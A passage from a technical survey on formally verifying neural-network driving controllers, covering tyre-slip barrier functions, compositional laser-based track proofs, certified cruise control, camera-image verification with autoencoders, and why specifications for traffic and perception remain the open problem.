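The path-following proofs all use a kinematic model, which assumes that the wheels roll exactly where they point. The speed v multiplies both of the model's equations, so it affects how quickly the car moves through the state space but not in which direction. In continuous time, a V that is valid at 0.5 metres per second is therefore also valid at 50. Real tyres, however, can provide only so much sideways force. The tightest bend that Reed and colleagues' formula allows requires a sideways acceleration of 0.19 metres per second squared at 0.5 metres per second. At 5 metres per second it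 requires 19, almost twice the acceleration of gravity, and an ordinary car would slide off the path.

Qin, Weng and Gao (2022), in *Quantifying Safety of Learning-based Self-Driving Control Using Almost-Barrier Functions*, included sliding. Their model adds two state variables, the car's sideways speed v_y and the rate r at which it turns. The sideways force on the front tyres is −cα, where c is their stiffness and α is the angle between the direction in which they point and the direction in which they move:

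α = arctan((v_y + ℓr)/v_x) − δ.

Here v_x is the forward speed, ℓ is the distance from the centre of gravity to the front axle and δ is the steering angle. Steering changes the size of the force through α and its direction through a factor cos δ, so the command no longer enters linearly. Replacing the command with its tangent solves this problem in the kinematic model but not here. Even this model overestimates the force in hard corners, because it lets the force grow in proportion to α without limit.

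Qin and colleagues trained a controller with two layers of 128 neurons to set both the steering angle and the acceleration. They assumed they could run the simulator but not read its equations. They then trained a barrier network to separate states the car visited on successful trips from the surrounding states, and divided the network's boundary into cells. An almost-barrier function meets the rate-of-change condition on most, but not necessarily all, of its boundary.

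| Simulator | Target speed | Variables in the barrier function | Cells | Share of boundary certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinematic model | 30 m/s | 3 of 3 | 742,500 | 99.05% |
| Model with sliding tyres | 10 m/s | 2 of 5 | 22,500 | 86.4% |
| TORCS, a detailed racing simulator | 20 m/s | 2 | 22,500 | 91.14% |

A car that can slide has to slow down before a sharp corner, which gives the set of safe states an irregular shape that was hard for a network to capture. Qin and colleagues therefore kept only the distance and heading errors and took the values of the other variables from the most similar recorded state. A certified cell covers only speeds and turning rates like those on the recorded trips. If the 22,500 cells form a square grid, there are 150 along each side, and the same resolution in all five variables would take 76 billion cells.

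"Certified" also has a weaker meaning here than in the path-following proofs. Qin and colleagues had no proven Lipschitz constant. They estimated the slopes of the dynamics from differences between nearby samples and assumed that the remaining error was small, so the percentages are estimates. Many paths may also lead to the uncertified states, even if those states are a small share of the total.

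In simulation, the neural controller left the region less often than the Stanley rule or a model predictive controller. That comparison favours the neural controller because its own trips determined the region's shape. A more practical use of the result is a monitor that alerts a human driver when the car could reach an uncertified part of the boundary within 50 time steps. None of the three simulations included obstacles or overtaking.

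### Long tracks and laser sensors

The controllers described so far receive the car's exact position relative to the path. *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues, 2021) certifies a controller that steers a small racing car using only a laser scanner, which measures the distance to the nearest wall in 21 directions. The model has four state variables, two for position and one each for heading and speed. The throttle is constant, with a top speed of 2.4 metres per second, and the controller sets the steering angle ten times per second.

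Verifying such a car's path around a whole track is impractical because the verifier's errors grow with every step. Ivanov and colleagues built tracks from five types of segment: straights, and left and right turns of 90 or 120 degrees. For each type, they proved that a car entering through a small box of states reaches an exit box without touching a wall. Every exit box lies inside the entry box of the next segment, whatever its type. By induction, the car safely completes any sequence of these segments, however long.

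The car uses two steering networks, each with two layers of 64 neurons, and other networks that predict the current segment's type. These predictions are sometimes wrong when a turn is still far away, but the proof covers the whole program, including these errors. Dividing the track into segments also helped training, since single networks trained on an entire track never completed a lap, even with 256 neurons per layer.

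The entry box they computed is only 8 centimetres wide on a track 1.5 metres wide, and it allows heading errors of less than half a degree. Even so, they had to split each turn into 1,000 cases, and the average time per case ranged from 5.8 to 12.2 hours across the four turns. If each case occupied one processor core, all four took about 36,500 core hours, or 19 days on their 80-core machine.

Much of this work came from an additional uncertainty about where the car is when the controller first responds to a new segment. The controller acts only every 0.1 seconds, so the car may already be up to 25 centimetres into the segment. When Ivanov and colleagues ignored this delay, 20 cases per turn were enough. To account for it, they divided the 25 centimetres into 50 pieces, which multiplied the number of cases by 50.

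The laser readings add to the difficulty because a ray may hit one wall from some states in a box and a different wall from others. The verifier must then check both possibilities, and some cases split into more than 70 branches. The work grows exponentially with the number of rays, so the proof used 21 of the scanner's 1,081 rays.

### Other cars and their drivers

For speed control, Teuber and colleagues certified a network that can choose any acceleration within its limits. It follows one other car, and its two inputs are the gap p and the relative speed v, which is negative when the gap is closing. VerSAILLE, the method described with the highway car, here requires that the network keep the car in states where

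p > 0 and 2Bp ≥ v²,

with B as the strongest braking. This guarantees safety for trips of any length.

One network had two layers of 64 ReLU neurons and another had four. The checks took between 47 and 300 seconds, depending on the network and on how finely the program approximated the squared terms. In the larger network, about 3 per cent of inputs led to an unsafe command. For example, with a gap of around 5 and a closing speed of around 25, full braking would have stopped the approach within 3.1 units of distance, but the network's command led to a crash.

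Teuber and colleagues then retrained this network twice, starting about 13 per cent of its training episodes in the unsafe regions. The retrained network was safe except where the gap was below 0.08 and the relative speed was between −2 and 0.1, and they propose using an emergency brake there. They also tried four tools that follow the closed loop forward in time, but only one proved anything. It took 711 seconds to prove that the system stays safe for 0.1 seconds when it starts from 0.009 per cent of the states.

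The braking limit in this test was 100. In metres per second squared, that would be about ten times the acceleration of gravity, so the result applies more to a benchmark than to a real car. An engineer could repeat the check with realistic limits, because the proof about the physics leaves the braking limit as a symbol, B.

The assumption that the car ahead never changes its speed is more serious. Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second, 2 metres apart. The relative speed is zero, so the condition holds. If the car ahead then brakes as hard as the controlled car can, and the controlled car reacts 0.1 seconds later, the controlled car needs 3 metres more to stop than the car ahead and hits it. Prebet and colleagues' theorem for the highway car allows for such braking and covers continuous acceleration, so existing tools could probably close this gap.

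Deciding what to assume about other drivers is harder when there are several lanes. If the specification allows any neighbouring car to swerve into the controlled car's lane at any moment, there may be no safe command, in which case no certificate exists. If it rules out sudden swerves, the certificate no longer applies when a driver makes one. The engineer has to choose a limit between these extremes, and that limit cannot be calculated from the network.

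Every additional car also enlarges the region that the verifier has to check. Suppose the controlled car needs three state variables, for its sideways position, heading and speed, and each other car in the lane adds two, for its position and speed. If the verifier cuts the range of each variable into 50 pieces, as Ivanov and colleagues did with their 25 centimetres, the number of boxes grows as follows:

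| Other cars | State variables | Boxes | Time at a million boxes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 125,000 | 0.1 seconds |
| 1 | 5 | 310 million | 5 minutes |
| 2 | 7 | 780 billion | 9 days |
| 3 | 9 | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 62 years |

A good verifier splits boxes only where it has to, so it may need far fewer of them. But the state must also include a sideways position, and perhaps a heading, for each car in another lane, which increases the number of boxes.

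Prebet and colleagues keep the physics manageable in their proof by considering the other cars one at a time. The network cannot be split up this way, because it takes the positions of all the cars as input together, and moving one car may change how the network responds to another. A proof that the network always keeps a safe distance from one car must therefore cover every possible arrangement of the others.

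### Camera images

Simple geometry gives a laser reading from the positions of the car and the walls, but no comparable formula gives a camera image, which also depends on the weather, the light, the road surface and everything else in view. A verifier therefore has no exact description of the images that can occur when, for example, the car is half a metre left of the lane centre.

Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, replace the missing formula with a network that generates images. They recorded images and steering commands from a simulated car on a single-lane track, and reduced each image to 80 by 64 grey pixels. Their method, SEVIN, then works in three steps:

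1. An autoencoder learns to compress each image into eight numbers and to reconstruct the image from them.
2. The program groups the compressed images by steering command and draws a flat-sided region around each group.
3. The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN treats the reconstruction network and the controller as one large network. It checks that every point in a region produces a steering command in the right range.

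They applied this to two controllers whose weights they could read, NvidiaNet and the 18-layer ResNet18. One property required that the controller never steer in the opposite direction to the bend in the image. Both controllers satisfied all five properties on ordinary images, and each check took less than a second. Checking pixels directly took 3 to 5 seconds.

When brightness varied between 80 and 120 per cent of normal, NvidiaNet no longer kept its steering in the required range on one group of bends. ResNet18 passed at that level but failed two properties when brightness varied between 50 and 150 per cent. One of these was the property about steering in the wrong direction, which it failed for one of the two directions.

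These proofs cover only images that the autoencoder can generate from the chosen regions. To apply them to real images, Parameshwaran and Wang assume that the controller responds almost identically to an image and its reconstruction, and they aim for a difference of about 1 per cent. Engineers can measure this difference on recorded images, but that doesn't guarantee it will be small on a new image. For example, if no training image contained a fallen tree, the autoencoder may leave the tree out of its reconstruction.

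The proofs do not include the car's motion either. A car that steers left on a left-hand bend can still drift out of its lane if it turns too little or too late. Parameshwaran and Wang leave modeling this motion to future work. They report that *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* had already combined generated images with a simplified model of the vehicle's motion in 2021. Adding the motion is therefore possible, but the guarantee still applies only to generated images.

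### Faster verifiers or a better specification

These results may mainly reflect a shortage of computing power. Verifiers have improved quickly, and Ledesma Martin and Pauli trained and certified a path-following controller in only a few minutes on a desktop processor. Shi and colleagues made the proof for a six-variable drone much faster by training its networks to be easy to verify. If this progress continues, a proof for a car with sliding tyres, five state variables and known equations seems within reach. Qin and colleagues' 2022 figure of 86 per cent should not count as a limit on what is possible now.

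But a faster verifier helps less with traffic. In the table of boxes, each additional car multiplies the work by 2,500, so even a thousandfold speedup cannot make up for one more car. Progress would have to come from methods that avoid most of the splitting, such as training for tight bounds or dividing the task as Ivanov and colleagues did. Their measurements also suggest that the network does not always take most of the verification time. Network calculations took only about 5 per cent of the time for each turn, and the rest went mostly into the car's motion and the laser geometry. Tighter bounds on the network would still help, because loose ones force the verifier to follow more branches.

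The other interpretation is that engineers lack a specification, a precise statement of what other drivers may do and how far the car's sensors may be wrong. The camera study supports this view most strongly. Its verifier handled an 18-layer network in less than a second, but the result does not show that the car stays in its lane. A faster verifier would not close that gap, because it would still prove the same limited property.

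A useful specification for perception might require that the estimated distance to every nearby car always be within half a metre of the true distance. A certificate could then include a margin for that error, as other proofs do for errors in a learned model. But somebody would have to show that the limit holds in fog, at night and when facing a low sun. Without a formula for the images, the evidence has to come from recorded samples, which support a statistical claim about similar conditions rather than a proof about all conditions.

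Limited computing power probably explains why these studies have not proved more about tyres and long tracks. For camera-based driving in traffic, the lack of a specification seems to be the greater obstacle, because even a fast verifier would have no complete claim to check.

### The part that is still open

| Study | Continuous command | Other cars | Input to the controller | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
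| Reed and colleagues | Steering | None | Exact position and heading | Proof outside a region around the target, plus trials on a small vehicle |
| *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* | Steering | None | Exact position and heading | Proof outside a small region around the target |
| Qin and colleagues | Steering and acceleration | None | State from the simulator | Estimates that cover 86 to 99 per cent of a boundary |
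| Ivanov and colleagues | Steering | None | 21 simulated laser distances | Proof for any sequence of five segment types |
| Teuber and colleagues | Acceleration | One, at constant speed | Exact gap and relative speed | Proof except at very small gaps |
| Parameshwaran and Wang | Steering | None | Generated camera images | Proof of steering ranges, without the car's motion |

Qin and colleagues' controller is the only one that both steers and changes speed, but it lacks a full proof and does not account for traffic. Only Teuber and colleagues include another car, and their controller cannot steer. The open problem is to certify a single network that controls both steering and speed among other road users, using what its sensors actually record.

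Access to the weights would not solve this problem, because both a verifier and a runtime monitor would still need the assumptions about drivers and images. If the weights are secret, engineers would also need a proven Lipschitz constant and far more samples than they could collect for a state with this many variables.
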